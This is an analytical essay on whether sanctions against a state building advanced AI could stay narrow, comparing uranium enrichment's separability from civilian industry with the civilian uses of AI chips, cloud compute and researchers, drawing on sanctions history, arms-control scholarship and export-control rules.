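# Why AI's Place in the Civilian Economy Makes Targeted Sanctions Difficult

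## Targeted sanctions and the claim that AI escapes them

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that governments place on a state, organisation or person whose conduct they want to change, hinder or condemn. Since the 1990s, governments have mostly tried to keep sanctions narrow, to hurt the people responsible and spare everyone else. Several proposals for limiting advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely on sanctions against any state that builds it outside an agreed regime. The objection is that these sanctions could not stay narrow, because the chips, computing services and people behind advanced AI also serve ordinary industry.

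A comprehensive sanction bans most trade and finance with a whole country, so it affects everyone who lives there. A targeted sanction applies only to named people, firms, goods or activities. Security Council Report's *UN Sanctions* lists five main types in United Nations practice: diplomatic measures, travel bans, asset freezes, arms embargoes and bans on trade in particular commodities. A sectoral sanction covers one branch of an economy, such as diamonds or oil. *UN targeted sanctions datasets (1991–2013)* (Biersteker, Eckert and colleagues, 2018) counts sectoral sanctions as targeted. How narrow they are in practice depends on who else uses the goods. An embargo on rifles affects an army and its dealers, while an embargo on fuel affects every business that runs a truck.

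An export control is a rule requiring a government licence before a seller can send listed goods, software or know-how to certain places or users. Governments keep these licensing rules in force all the time. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the main licensing system for commercial goods. When officials refuse every licence for a country, the effect is much the same as a sectoral sanction.

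### Why governments moved to targeted sanctions

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions twice between 1945 and 1990 and twelve times in the 1990s. The heaviest were imposed on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Drezner (2011) recounts in *Sanctions Sometimes Smart* that they cut Iraq's economic output roughly in half and caused a humanitarian crisis, yet Saddam Hussein stayed in power and kept obstructing weapons inspectors. Much of the world blamed the United States and the UN for the suffering. Smuggling and corruption also flourished in Iraq and across its borders. Scholars who studied conditions inside sanctioned countries found a reason for the poor results. An authoritarian ruler decides who gets scarce goods, so he can reward his supporters while people without political power bear the shortage.

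Diplomats and academics worked out targeted sanctions together as an alternative to comprehensive ones. Switzerland opened a series of meetings on financial sanctions at Interlaken in 1998. According to SECO's *Smart sanctions*, a Swiss government account, the meetings produced a manual in 2001. Germany then held talks on arms embargoes and travel bans, and Sweden on how the UN implements sanctions. The Security Council has imposed no comprehensive sanctions since 1994 and lifted the last of them, on Iraq, in 2003.

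The Council then applied the new approach to nuclear programmes. *Targeting Bad Apples or the Whole Barrel?* (2021), a study of sanctions against Iran and North Korea, describes the targeted measures there as a response to the devastation in Iraq. In December 2006, Resolution 1737 banned the supply of nuclear-related goods to Iran and froze the assets of listed people and companies. Such measures are the obvious model for anyone who wants to stop an AI programme without punishing a population.

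Drezner credits targeted sanctions with solving political problems for the governments that impose them, but finds no systematic evidence that they win more concessions than broader sanctions do from the governments on the receiving end. Targeted sanctions also tend to spread beyond their targets. United Nations University's *UN Targeted Sanctions* (2017) describes how banks that cannot tell whether a payment might benefit a sanctioned party stop dealing with anyone in the country. Banks could widen a sanction on almost anything this way, so some of the breadth of any future AI sanction would not be due to the technology. The argument about AI concerns a separate cause of breadth, the goods themselves.

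### Denial and coercion

Denial means using sanctions to keep a programme from getting what it needs. Drezner judges that the embargo on Iraq was quite effective in preventing Saddam Hussein from developing weapons of mass destruction, whatever else it failed to do. It was the widest embargo available, however, so the case does not show whether a narrower one would have been enough. Coercion means imposing costs until a government changes its policy. UN sanctions on Libya in the 1990s aimed to make it hand over suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. In *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, Biersteker and van Bergeijk credit the diplomatic breakthrough to a promise to suspend those sanctions.

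In the same study, UN targeted sanctions achieved their purpose 10% of the time when the aim was to coerce, and 27% of the time when the aim was to constrain the target or to send a signal. Constraint here is close to denial, though it also includes merely raising the target's costs. The figures suggest that denial is a more realistic goal than coercion, but still an unlikely one.

The two aims differ in how broad the sanctions must be. A coalition that wants to coerce can target anything the other government values, such as its rulers' bank accounts or the country's oil sales, even if the target has no connection with AI. It needs broad sanctions only if narrow ones hurt too little. A coalition that wants to deny the AI programme its inputs must cut them off wherever they circulate. If the programme buys the same processors as the country's banks and hospitals, the coalition must either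 refuse to supply the banks and hospitals too or find a way to trust each buyer. The claim that AI cannot be separated from civilian life therefore matters mainly for denial.

### A state outside the agreement

The most detailed version of the situation is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organisation that campaigns for a halt. In their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China bans training AI systems with more than a fixed amount of computation and monitors smaller training runs. The coalition first responds to states that stay outside with export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. If a state goes ahead anyway, the coalition turns to diplomacy and economic sanctions, and then to other means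 of disrupting the work.

Others assume something similar. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, supposes that the NATO states and China sign an agreement while a few much less capable countries do not. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that member states could withhold the best chips from any country that sets itself up as an unregulated "compute haven". Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems.

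A frontier AI programme tries to train systems that match or surpass the most capable existing ones. It needs many thousands of AI chips, data centres to house them, and roughly as much electricity as a large power station produces. It also needs training data and skilled researchers. Scher and colleagues think there are thousands or tens of thousands of such researchers in the world.

A determined government could also have its data centre running before sanctions changed its behaviour. Finke cites about four months as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and twelve months as the fastest planned schedule for one drawing a gigawatt. Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that about 40% of the sanctions that do change a government's behaviour succeed within the first year, so more than half take longer. This gives a coalition a reason to prefer denial, but sanctions aimed at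 denial are the hardest to keep narrow.

### The argument in five steps

The parts of the argument appear in several places, usually in disputes that are more about treaties than sanctions. Put in order, they are as follows.

1. A narrow sanction needs a target that the senders can cut off from the rest of the economy. The experience of Iraq and Russia, where governments restricted everyday goods, bears on this.
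2. Uranium enrichment, the process that turns natural uranium into reactor fuel or bomb material, is such a target. The evidence is how the civilian nuclear industry gets its fuel, and how easily inspectors can tell a peaceful plant from a military one.
3. AI compute, cloud services and skilled people are not such targets. Here the evidence is who buys the chips, who rents them and where the researchers work.
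4. So a measure strong enough to stop an AI programme must hit ordinary industry. The closest thing to a trial is the series of US controls on chip exports from 2022 to 2026.
5. So the measure becomes broad economic warfare. Whether it must depends on how much harm the restrictions do, and on whether exemptions can contain it.

The move to ordinary industry in the fourth step is less secure than it looks. A programme needs all of its inputs at once, so a coalition has to withhold only one. Even if electricity and programmers serve everyone, the coalition can target an input that hardly anyone else buys. The usual candidate is the machines that print circuits on silicon. The conclusion holds only if ordinary industry shares every input the programme cannot do without.

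A coalition imposing sanctions from outside is in a worse position than an inspector. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose can allow plenty of civilian AI because inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips and could check how they were used. A state that has refused to join will not admit those inspectors. The coalition can then decide whether chips go to that state, and to which buyers, but it has little say over their use once they arrive. Sanctions may therefore be unable to separate uses of chips that an inspector could tell apart.

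The last step depends on how severe the harm is. A measure that makes computing somewhat more expensive for a country's firms and one that halves its national income both hit ordinary industry, but only the second deserves to be called economic warfare. The first four steps don't establish which kind a coalition would need.

### Who has made the argument

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, December 2025), a working paper on why people fail to coordinate, compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions. For dual use, meaning that a technology has both civilian and military applications, it lists nuclear weapons as "Separable (enrichment)" and AI as "Inseparable". Dasdan reasons that power stations run on low-enriched uranium and bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so monitors can watch the level of enrichment, whereas the same AI models, training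 methods and hardware serve both purposes. Dasdan calls this the decisive barrier, because "stopping military AI requires stopping economic AI".

The paper asserts this more than it demonstrates it. Dasdan gives no figures on who uses AI hardware, and in discussing electricity monitoring he contrasts power supplies with "specialized AI chips that have limited alternative uses", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the hardware is inseparable from civilian use. He also distinguishes military from civilian AI, whereas Scher and colleagues set limits by the scale of training and would permit most present civilian uses. The argument against sanctions has to show that very large training efforts cannot be distinguished from ordinary computing, or that sanctions cannot cut off their resources without also cutting off ordinary computing. Dasdan addresses neither point.

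In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations describe the nuclear non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel. It lets some countries have nuclear material for energy and keeps it from others that want bombs. Such a cartel works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere, and Kahn and Horowitz write that AI has "no equivalent excludable input". They concede that chips come close, since one company in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones and depends on machines from one company in the Netherlands. But they point to reports of large-scale smuggling into China and expect Chinese firms to catch up eventually.

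This complaint is partly different, because whether suppliers can withhold a product is separate from whether withholding it spares civilians. By their account, suppliers can withhold enriched uranium and spare civilians. Withholding a chip might be easy but leave a hospital without computing, or smugglers might get the chip through even if few civilians depend on it. Their article is mostly about leakage, which widens sanctions only indirectly, when officials extend the rules to more products and countries to stop it. Their other point, that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across every sector, is the one that supports the five steps.

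*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the opposite case about chips. It defends a plan for the United States and China to register and inspect AI chips. One reader had objected that these chips are "omni-use", mere variants of the processors in everyone's devices. The post replies that a leading AI chip costs about $40,000, so nobody has one in a laptop, and only a few large companies make or buy them in quantity. This reply is more convincing than the objection, but a sanction on AI chips would still hurt ordinary businesses, because they rent the chips from the companies that buy them and would lose the service.

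The two sides can easily talk past each other, as they did in one exchange on an internet forum. One participant favoured a treaty under which every country restricts AI within its own borders, and compared it to the nuclear non-proliferation treaties. Another replied that the comparison fails because uranium is an input to a general-purpose technology, electricity, whereas AI chips "are themselves a general purpose technology". Controlling them, this participant argued, would mean "draconian limits on every person and industry". The first answered that the comparison was only about the risk to a head of state, who may face war or sanctions for building what the treaty forbids.

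That answer is sound as an account of coercion. A threat of war or sanctions does not depend on whether chips can be separated from civilian uses, and Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that threatening sanctions works better than imposing them. But the answer does not solve the problem of denial, because a government that ignores the threat will keep buying chips. Neither participant disputed the premise that governments can police uranium enrichment without targeting the people who use the electricity.

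## How separable uranium enrichment is from civilian industry

That premise combines two claims. The first is that an outsider can tell a plant making reactor fuel from a plant making bomb material. The second is that a country could do without an enrichment plant with little effect on factories and households. Dasdan relied on the first claim when he called nuclear weapons separable. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) conclude in *Dual Use Deception* that the first claim is false and the second is true. Sanctions depend mainly on the second.

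### Two dimensions of dual use

Vaynman and Volpe wanted to explain why governments have limited some weapons by treaty but failed to limit others. Because nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, calling a technology dual-use explains little by itself, so they score each technology on two scales.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones. It depends on physical features, whether the two versions share a development and production process, whether states deploy them differently, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a freighter because it has heavy guns and armour and shipyards build it differently. Military and civilian biotechnology are harder to tell apart, partly because the lethal agents are microscopic and some have peaceful uses.

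Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It rises as the technology gains uses, as its cost per unit falls, and as more inventions build on it. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately because the two can differ. For example, armies use armoured vehicles widely, while civilians need them for little beyond moving cash.

Each scale creates a different problem for a treaty. When civilian and military uses look alike, each side needs inspectors or very good intelligence to catch the other cheating. When a technology is widespread, inspectors will also see unrelated weapons and trade secrets. Treaties are hardest to reach when both problems occur, because governments refuse the inspections a treaty would need. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

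To test the theory, they listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, and checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. A few technologies changed over time and were counted more than once, which gave 29 cases. They wrote a case study of each and scored it high or low on each scale.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Cases | What governments managed |
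|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 2, including long-range rockets after 1970 | Limits on missiles and on weapons in orbit |
| Low | High | 5, including drones, cyber weapons and satellites after 1970 | Nothing, apart from a ban on biological weapons that has no inspections |
| Low | Low | 6, including nuclear technology | Inspections or narrow bans in three cases, nothing in the other three |
| High | High | 16, including warships and aircraft | Many limits, which states checked through intelligence or restricted inspections |

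The most persuasive cases are technologies whose military and civilian versions became easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to freeze their ballistic missiles and failed. Soviet space launchers and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted inspections, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, and the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans dropped the demand for inspections, and the two governments signed limits. The rivals were the same, but their missiles had become easier to distinguish from space rockets. Satellite photography had also improved, and Vaynman and Volpe rely on intelligence reports to argue that this mattered less.

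The scoring is less reliable, because the two researchers who proposed the theory also assigned the scores, and a scale with only two values leaves out a lot of detail. It is a good guide to which features of a technology matter, but a weaker guide to how much they matter.

Civilian nuclear technology is hard to distinguish from military nuclear technology, but it is largely separate from the rest of the economy. A civilian programme uses the same enrichment plants as a weapons programme, follows the same path until the last stage, and can switch quickly to making weapons once it has a stock of material. Yet seventy years of development have produced only three products from the nuclear fuel cycle: electricity, explosives and radioisotopes. Vaynman and Volpe think governments tolerate International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections of civilian nuclear sites because of this isolation.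 When West German officials objected in 1967 that Soviet inspectors might spy on industry, they were worried only about the nuclear industry.

AI is not among the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe left out components, production methods and anything that cannot be a weapon by itself, but they gave quick scores to a dozen of the excluded technologies. They rated both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. In their conclusion, they predict the same for military AI and advise governments to regulate conduct, because governments will not be able to verify limits on capabilities. These judgements are rough. "Semiconductors", for example, includes both washing-machine controllers and data-centre processors, and a sanction might target only the processors.

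### From inspections to sanctions

Vaynman and Volpe study treaties that states have agreed to follow, and the harm they consider is that of letting inspectors in, not the damage done by cutting a country off from a technology. Their scales therefore change meaning when applied to sanctions.

Sanctions depend only on how integrated a technology is with the civilian economy, because the coalition's concern is who else would lose their supplies. Inspections raise a different concern, which is what else the inspectors might see. Vaynman and Volpe group chemical technology with nuclear technology because only specialised units handled chemical weapons, although they note that the civilian chemical industry reaches into many sectors of the world economy. Negotiators still managed to write an inspection treaty, but a coalition that tried to stop a chemical weapons programme by withholding chemicals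 would shut down farms and factories.

A coalition can exempt harmless buyers from sanctions only if suppliers can tell them apart from other buyers. If hardly any buyers are harmless, though, refusing all of them does little damage to civilian industry. The claim that uranium enrichment is easy to sanction therefore depends on enrichment having few ties to civilian industry, not on suppliers being able to tell buyers apart.

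### How the same machines make fuel and bombs

Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction by itself. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3% to 5%, and bomb designers prefer more than 90%.

Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their difference in mass, which is about 1%. A conversion plant first turns mined uranium oxide into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas at fairly low temperatures. The enrichment plant feeds the gas into a centrifuge, a narrow cylinder whose rotor spins in a vacuum at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, and the gas near the centre becomes very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each centrifuge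 enriches the gas so little, operators connect hundreds or thousands in a cascade. Each one passes its richer gas forward to the next and its poorer gas back to the one before. Enriched product leaves one end of the cascade, and waste, known as tails, leaves the other, usually containing 0.2% to 0.4% uranium-235.

The industry measures the effort in separative work units (SWU). The amount depends only on the quantities and concentrations that go in and come out, whatever the machinery. Suppose F kilograms of feed yield P kilograms of product and T kilograms of tails, with uranium-235 shares of xf, xp and xt. No uranium-235 disappears on the way, so

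F/P = (xp − xt) / (xf − xt), and T = F − P.

Physicists assign each concentration a value, V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)], and the separative work is the total value that comes out minus the value that went in:

SWU = P·V(xp) + T·V(xt) − F·V(xf).

For one kilogram of reactor fuel enriched to 5%, made from natural uranium at 0.7% with tails at 0.3%, the first equation gives 11.75 kilograms of feed and 10.75 kilograms of tails. The second gives 2.650 + (10.75 × 5.771) − (11.75 × 4.885), or about 7.3 SWU. The same calculation for one kilogram at 93% gives 202 SWU. *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, a May 2026 explainer by the physicist Holdren, uses these rates to compare a large power reactor with a bomb.

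| | One year's fuel for a 1,000-megawatt reactor | One implosion bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | 20,000 kg at 5% | 25 kg at 93% |
| Natural uranium needed | 235,000 kg | about 5,800 kg |
| Separative work | 146,000 SWU | about 5,050 SWU |

A plant that can fuel one reactor could therefore enrich enough uranium for about 29 such bombs a year, or about 15 of the cruder gun-type design, which needs roughly 50 kilograms. The 25 kilograms in the table is close to the IAEA's benchmark for one weapon, a "significant quantity" of 25 kilograms of uranium-235. VCDNP's *HALEU Some Safeguards Implications* (2024), a paper from a disarmament centre in Vienna, gives this as about 27.8 kilograms of uranium at 90%.

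The head start that reactor fuel gives toward a bomb is more worrying than the annual total. By the time uranium reaches 5%, the plant has done 71% of the work of enriching it to 93%, because most of the effort goes into processing the large mass of natural uranium at the start. With another 1,450 SWU, about 490 kilograms of 5% fuel, one fortieth of the reactor's yearly supply, would make the core of an implosion bomb. Holdren estimates that 2,900 modern centrifuges could keep the reactor supplied, and in theory those machines could do the remaining work for a bomb in under four days. Some advanced reactors would use fuel enriched to nearly 20%, by which point about 90% of the work is done.

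Real operators would need longer, because a cascade arranged for fuel does not produce weapons-grade uranium in one pass. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, writes in *Uranium Enrichment* that bomb material comes from "plants specially designed" to reach at least 90%, while Vaynman and Volpe write that the same plant that makes fuel can keep enriching. These accounts differ less than they seem to, because operators can reconnect the machines or run the gas through again, and a government that has learned to build one kind of cascade can build the other kind.

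Dasdan's version of the argument therefore needs correcting. He is right that monitors can watch the level of enrichment, but they can do so only from inside the plant. Vaynman and Volpe quote a US official who said in 1967 that intelligence can often find a nuclear site, but that what happens inside "is usually impossible to determine without inspection". Electricity use does not help much either. By Holdren's figures, the centrifuges needed to fuel a large reactor draw at most 2.5 megawatts, which a medium-sized factory could match. Once a state has expelled inspectors, a coalition cannot permit that state's civilian centrifuges while forbidding its military ones, so it has to treat all of them as suspect.

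### Who depends on an enrichment plant

Sanctions can target uranium enrichment because so few people depend on an enrichment plant. The World Nuclear Association counts three large international sellers of enrichment: Orano in France, Rosatom in Russia and the British, Dutch and German company Urenco. China's state company supplies mostly its own market. For years these firms have had more capacity than their customers need. Enrichment makes up only about 5% of the cost of nuclear electricity, so paying twice the usual price for it would raise the cost of electricity from a country's reactors by about 5%.

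The United States has 94 reactors, more than any other country, but does not enrich all the fuel they use. They need about 15 million SWU a year. According to Power Magazine's *America's Only Commercial Uranium Enricher Is Privately Building a New Plant*, adding 2.1 million SWU will expand the country's one commercial-scale plant by nearly 50%. That implies a present capacity of a little over 4 million SWU, less than a third of what the reactors need.

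Iran is a clearer example. Its one power reactor, at Bushehr, needs around 150,000 SWU a year. Holdren estimates that before the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, the country had 20,000 to 22,000 centrifuges with a combined capacity of 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year, too little to fuel Bushehr. Russia supplies the reactor's fuel and takes it back after use, so a coalition could have deprived Iran of every centrifuge without reducing its electricity supply.

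Sanctions that target only enrichment need some arrangement that lets the country keep buying reactor fuel, because otherwise it loses its nuclear electricity too. A government under sanctions has reason to doubt that suppliers will keep selling, and Iran has more reason than most. It was a part-owner of Eurodif, the company that ran a large enrichment plant in France, and the World Nuclear Association notes that its access to the output was "constrained". Holdren lists a hedge against losing Russian fuel as one possible reason for Iran's own enrichment programme, alongside the option of a weapon. Suppliers have tried to address this worry. Since 2010, a site at Angarsk in Siberia has held a reserve of reactor fuel that the IAEA can call on for countries that lose their supplier.

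The Security Council's first sanctions on Iran treated uranium enrichment separately from civilian power. Resolution 1737 banned nuclear goods but exempted finished fuel for reactors of the Bushehr type. The coalition withheld enrichment equipment but let the fuel through, so the people who used the electricity were unaffected.

### The trouble with components

Nobody outside the nuclear industry wants a uranium centrifuge, but other industries use many of the same materials and parts. Aircraft makers use carbon fibre and very strong steels, factories use frequency converters to set the speed of electric motors, and chipmakers and food packers use vacuum pumps. Vaynman and Volpe's quick scoring gives vacuum pumps the same scores as semiconductors. If a coalition had to withhold every part that a centrifuge builder might buy, enrichment would be much more like AI in how hard it is to separate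 from civilian industry.

Exporting countries have dealt with this since the 1970s through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 governments that coordinate their export rules without a binding treaty. The group keeps two lists. The first, published in 1978, covers goods "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, such as reactors, enrichment plants and complete centrifuges. A country without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspections to buy them. The second, which dates from 1992, covers goods that would help a secret nuclear programme but also have other uses. Before selling these, the exporter must obtain a statement of where and how the buyer will use them, and an assurance that none will go into a bomb or an uninspected nuclear plant.

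Governments added the second list because one country had got around the first by buying ordinary industrial goods and using them to build the listed nuclear equipment. The Group's history does not name the country, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation identifies it as Iraq. In 2004 the Group also asked its members to require a licence for any item, listed or not, that might be meant for a nuclear explosive.

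So the controls on enrichment did widen, for the reason critics give about AI: the programme could draw on civilian trade. The Group has tried to limit the harm to that trade when choosing items. Its members ask whether weapons programmes have actually sought a product, how many suppliers there are, how much of it non-nuclear industry uses and what quantities a programme would need. They then set technical thresholds. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), an edition of the dual-use list, covers the alloy maraging steel only if it can reach a strength of 1,950 megapascals, and leaves out pieces no more than 75 millimetres long in any direction. The US Code of Federal Regulations lists the same strength for centrifuge rotors, so the threshold matches what a centrifuge needs. Other notes exempt furnaces for making computer chips, machine tools that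 only cut gears or crankshafts, and emeralds, which contain the controlled metal beryllium. The Group still adjusts such details, and a Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) presentation records new editions of both lists in April 2026.

Thresholds do not always separate civilian trade from dangerous trade. The list covers carbon fibre with a stiffness-to-weight ratio of 12.7 million metres or more. A standard aircraft grade, with a stiffness of 230 gigapascals and a density of 1.76 grams per cubic centimetre, has a ratio of about 13.3 million metres, so it is on the list. For a product like this, telling the two trades apart depends almost entirely on paperwork, which relies on the exporter believing the buyer.

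Export licensing works tolerably between countries on good terms. The Nuclear Suppliers Group says that almost all licence refusals have concerned countries with uninspected nuclear programmes. The Group is describing its own record, but the aircraft and wind-turbine industries have clearly not run short of carbon fibre. Exporters give little weight to assurances from buyers in a state they distrust, so licensing there becomes close to a ban. That state's ordinary manufacturers then lose high-grade steel and carbon fibre too. These manufacturers are a small part of the economy, and many can make do with lower grades, so the damage is real but far less than losing computing across every sector would cause.

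A coalition cannot count on component controls alone to stop an enrichment programme. A country may be able to build simple centrifuges in basic machine shops, though slowly and with many failures. If manufacturers learn to print precision parts from digital files, exporters will have even fewer distinctive goods to monitor. Enrichment is therefore largely, but not completely, separable from civilian industry. Suppliers can withhold complete plants with almost no harm to civilian industry, while withholding parts does modest harm and is less effective.

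### How the sanctions on Iran widened

Sanctions on Iran became some of the broadest in the world, which is puzzling if enrichment is this easy to isolate. They began narrowly, when Resolution 1737 banned goods on the nuclear-only list and left exporting governments to judge case by case whether a dual-use item would help enrichment. In 2008 the Security Council extended the ban to most of the dual-use list.

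The sanctions then became much broader. In July 2010 the United States passed a law to sanction companies that sold petrol to Iran and foreign banks that dealt with blacklisted Iranian banks. At the end of 2011 it threatened to sanction foreign banks that did business with Iran's central bank, but exempted those in countries that cut their purchases of Iranian oil. The European Union agreed in January 2012 to stop importing Iranian oil and froze the central bank's assets. Iran's oil exports roughly halved over the next two years.

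The overlap between enrichment and civilian industry explains why sanctions on Iran first widened from nuclear equipment to dual-use parts. It explains much less of the oil embargo, since enrichment does not depend on oil exports for its parts or materials. The best argument that the embargo denied Iran the means to enrich uranium is that oil paid for the programme, and the Security Council noted a "potential connection" of that kind in 2010. But a government that earns tens of billions of dollars from oil can protect a favoured project from even a large fall in income by cutting other spending first.

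Sanctioning a bank denies a weapons programme a particular supplier, but it can also disrupt civilian trade. The UN Security Council listed Bank Sepah in 2007 for financing missile procurement. A bank that pays for rotor steel also pays for wheat, so stopping the first payment can stop the second. Here a shared input widens the sanction, but that input is money, which every weapons programme needs, so it can't explain a difference between AI and uranium.

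The EU's 2012 regulation, which contained the oil ban, is evidence that coercion was the main cause of the later measures. Its nuclear annex, reproduced in Respectus' *Regulation 267/2012* (2012), refers to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of nuclear-only goods. The Europeans could still name the goods they wanted to withhold, but they banned oil as well.

The governments that had combined economic sanctions on Iran with controls on nuclear-related goods had little difficulty separating the two in the 2015 nuclear deal. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) summarises the deal as an exchange in which Iran accepted limits and inspections and the other side lifted economic sanctions. A coalition can trade away sanctions meant to apply pressure, but it would want to keep those that deprive the programme of parts. When the deal took effect in January 2016,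 Iran's oil and most of its banks returned to the market, while sales of nuclear-related goods still needed the Security Council's approval case by case.

Critics of sanctions can reasonably reply that the narrow measures came first and did not stop Iran. By 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. It had obtained the basic design abroad years earlier, and it bought materials through front companies that looked like ordinary importers. Insofar as those purchases succeeded because the goods had civilian uses, integration with civilian industry helped cause the oil embargo, since denying Iran the goods had failed and coercion was the next thing to try. How much it contributed is hard to say. Holdren puts the capacity of each Iranian centrifuge at between 0.8 and 10 SWU a year, against 50 for a modern commercial machine. Controls on materials may have kept that capacity low, though the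 old designs would have done so too.

Broad sanctions did not stop Iran's enrichment either. The United States left the nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Wasil and colleagues describe Iran reducing its compliance as the sanctions tightened. By the time of the 2025 strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

The claim that any measure strong enough to stop an AI programme must also hit ordinary industry implies that uranium is different, and that a narrow measure would have been strong enough to stop an enrichment programme. In Iran, the narrow ban on nuclear goods was not strong enough. The ban did little harm to civilians because enrichment is separable from civilian industry, but that separability did not guarantee that the ban would work.

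The last step of the argument, from hitting ordinary industry to broad economic warfare, is weaker. Governments waged something close to economic warfare on Iran over a technology that its economy barely used. They chose to do so after milder measures had disappointed them, and a coalition facing a defiant AI programme could make the same choice whatever chips are used for. A critic can fairly conclude that AI sanctions would probably end up broad, but not that AI's inseparability from civilian industry would be the reason. That would require showing that ordinary firms would suffer at the first stage, when the coalition is only trying to withhold what the programme needs. The obvious place to look is the market for AI chips.

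## AI chips and data centres as shared civilian equipment

Ordinary firms mostly rent AI chips or use products that run on them, so sales records alone don't show whom a chip embargo would hurt. Who would be hurt depends on what the chips in a country's data centres are used for, and how much of that use is for a frontier AI programme.

### What an AI chip does

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, programs that store what they have learned as a long list of numbers called weights. To answer a question, a computer turns it into numbers, multiplies them by the weights, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers. The basic step is the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). An ordinary processor does a few of these at once, and an AI chip does thousands. Engineers originally designed graphics chips to do this kind of arithmetic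 for images, because drawing a picture means repeating the same calculation for every pixel. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) traces the present era of AI to about 2010 to 2012, when researchers began training neural networks on graphics chips.

Training a network means running examples through it, measuring how wrong its output is, adjusting every weight to reduce the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Inference means running the finished network to answer a user's query. Both consist mostly of multiplying numbers and adding up the results, so a chip that trained a model last month can serve its users this month. Frontier training needs many thousands of chips joined by very fast connections, while a small group of chips can handle a single query, and some manufacturers sell chips tuned for inference. But the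 leading data-centre chips do both jobs well.

AI chips have many uses besides running language models. Instagram now chooses the posts in a user's feed with a large transformer, the type of neural network that language models use. Other models predict the shapes of proteins, steer robots or generate video. Hickey (2024) notes in *The GPT Dilemma* that computers a government has set aside for climate modelling can also run simulations for military planning. An inspector can tell from the chips how fast they are, but not which of these jobs they will do.

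### Measuring compute

American regulators measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the highest number of multiply-accumulates, in trillions, that the chip could in theory do each second. The 2 is there because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, which are less precise, so multiplying by the length puts fast rough arithmetic and slow precise arithmetic on one scale. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

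In October 2023, BIS set its main threshold at a TPP of 4,800. Sellers needed a licence to send chips above it to China and a number of other countries. A lower threshold of 1,600 applied to chips with a high TPP for their surface area, which made it harder to get round the rule by buying many small chips. Nvidia's H100, which researchers use as a yardstick for other chips, does 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

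TPP can be added up across chips, so officials can describe a shipment or a whole data centre with one number. A hundred thousand H100s come to about 1.6 billion. American exporters have to state this total when they apply for a licence, under rules reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Unique Application and Submission Requirements*. TPP was still in use in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review of some sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000. But TPP doesn't measure what a chip is used for, so an H100 has the same score whether it ranks advertisements or trains a frontier model.

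### Who uses the compute

The best public estimates of AI chip supply and use come from the research institute Epoch AI. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s. Operators need time to install chips, so perhaps 16 million were running. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much of this capacity the five best-supplied frontier developers were using. The last column below divides its middle estimates by 16 million.

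| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

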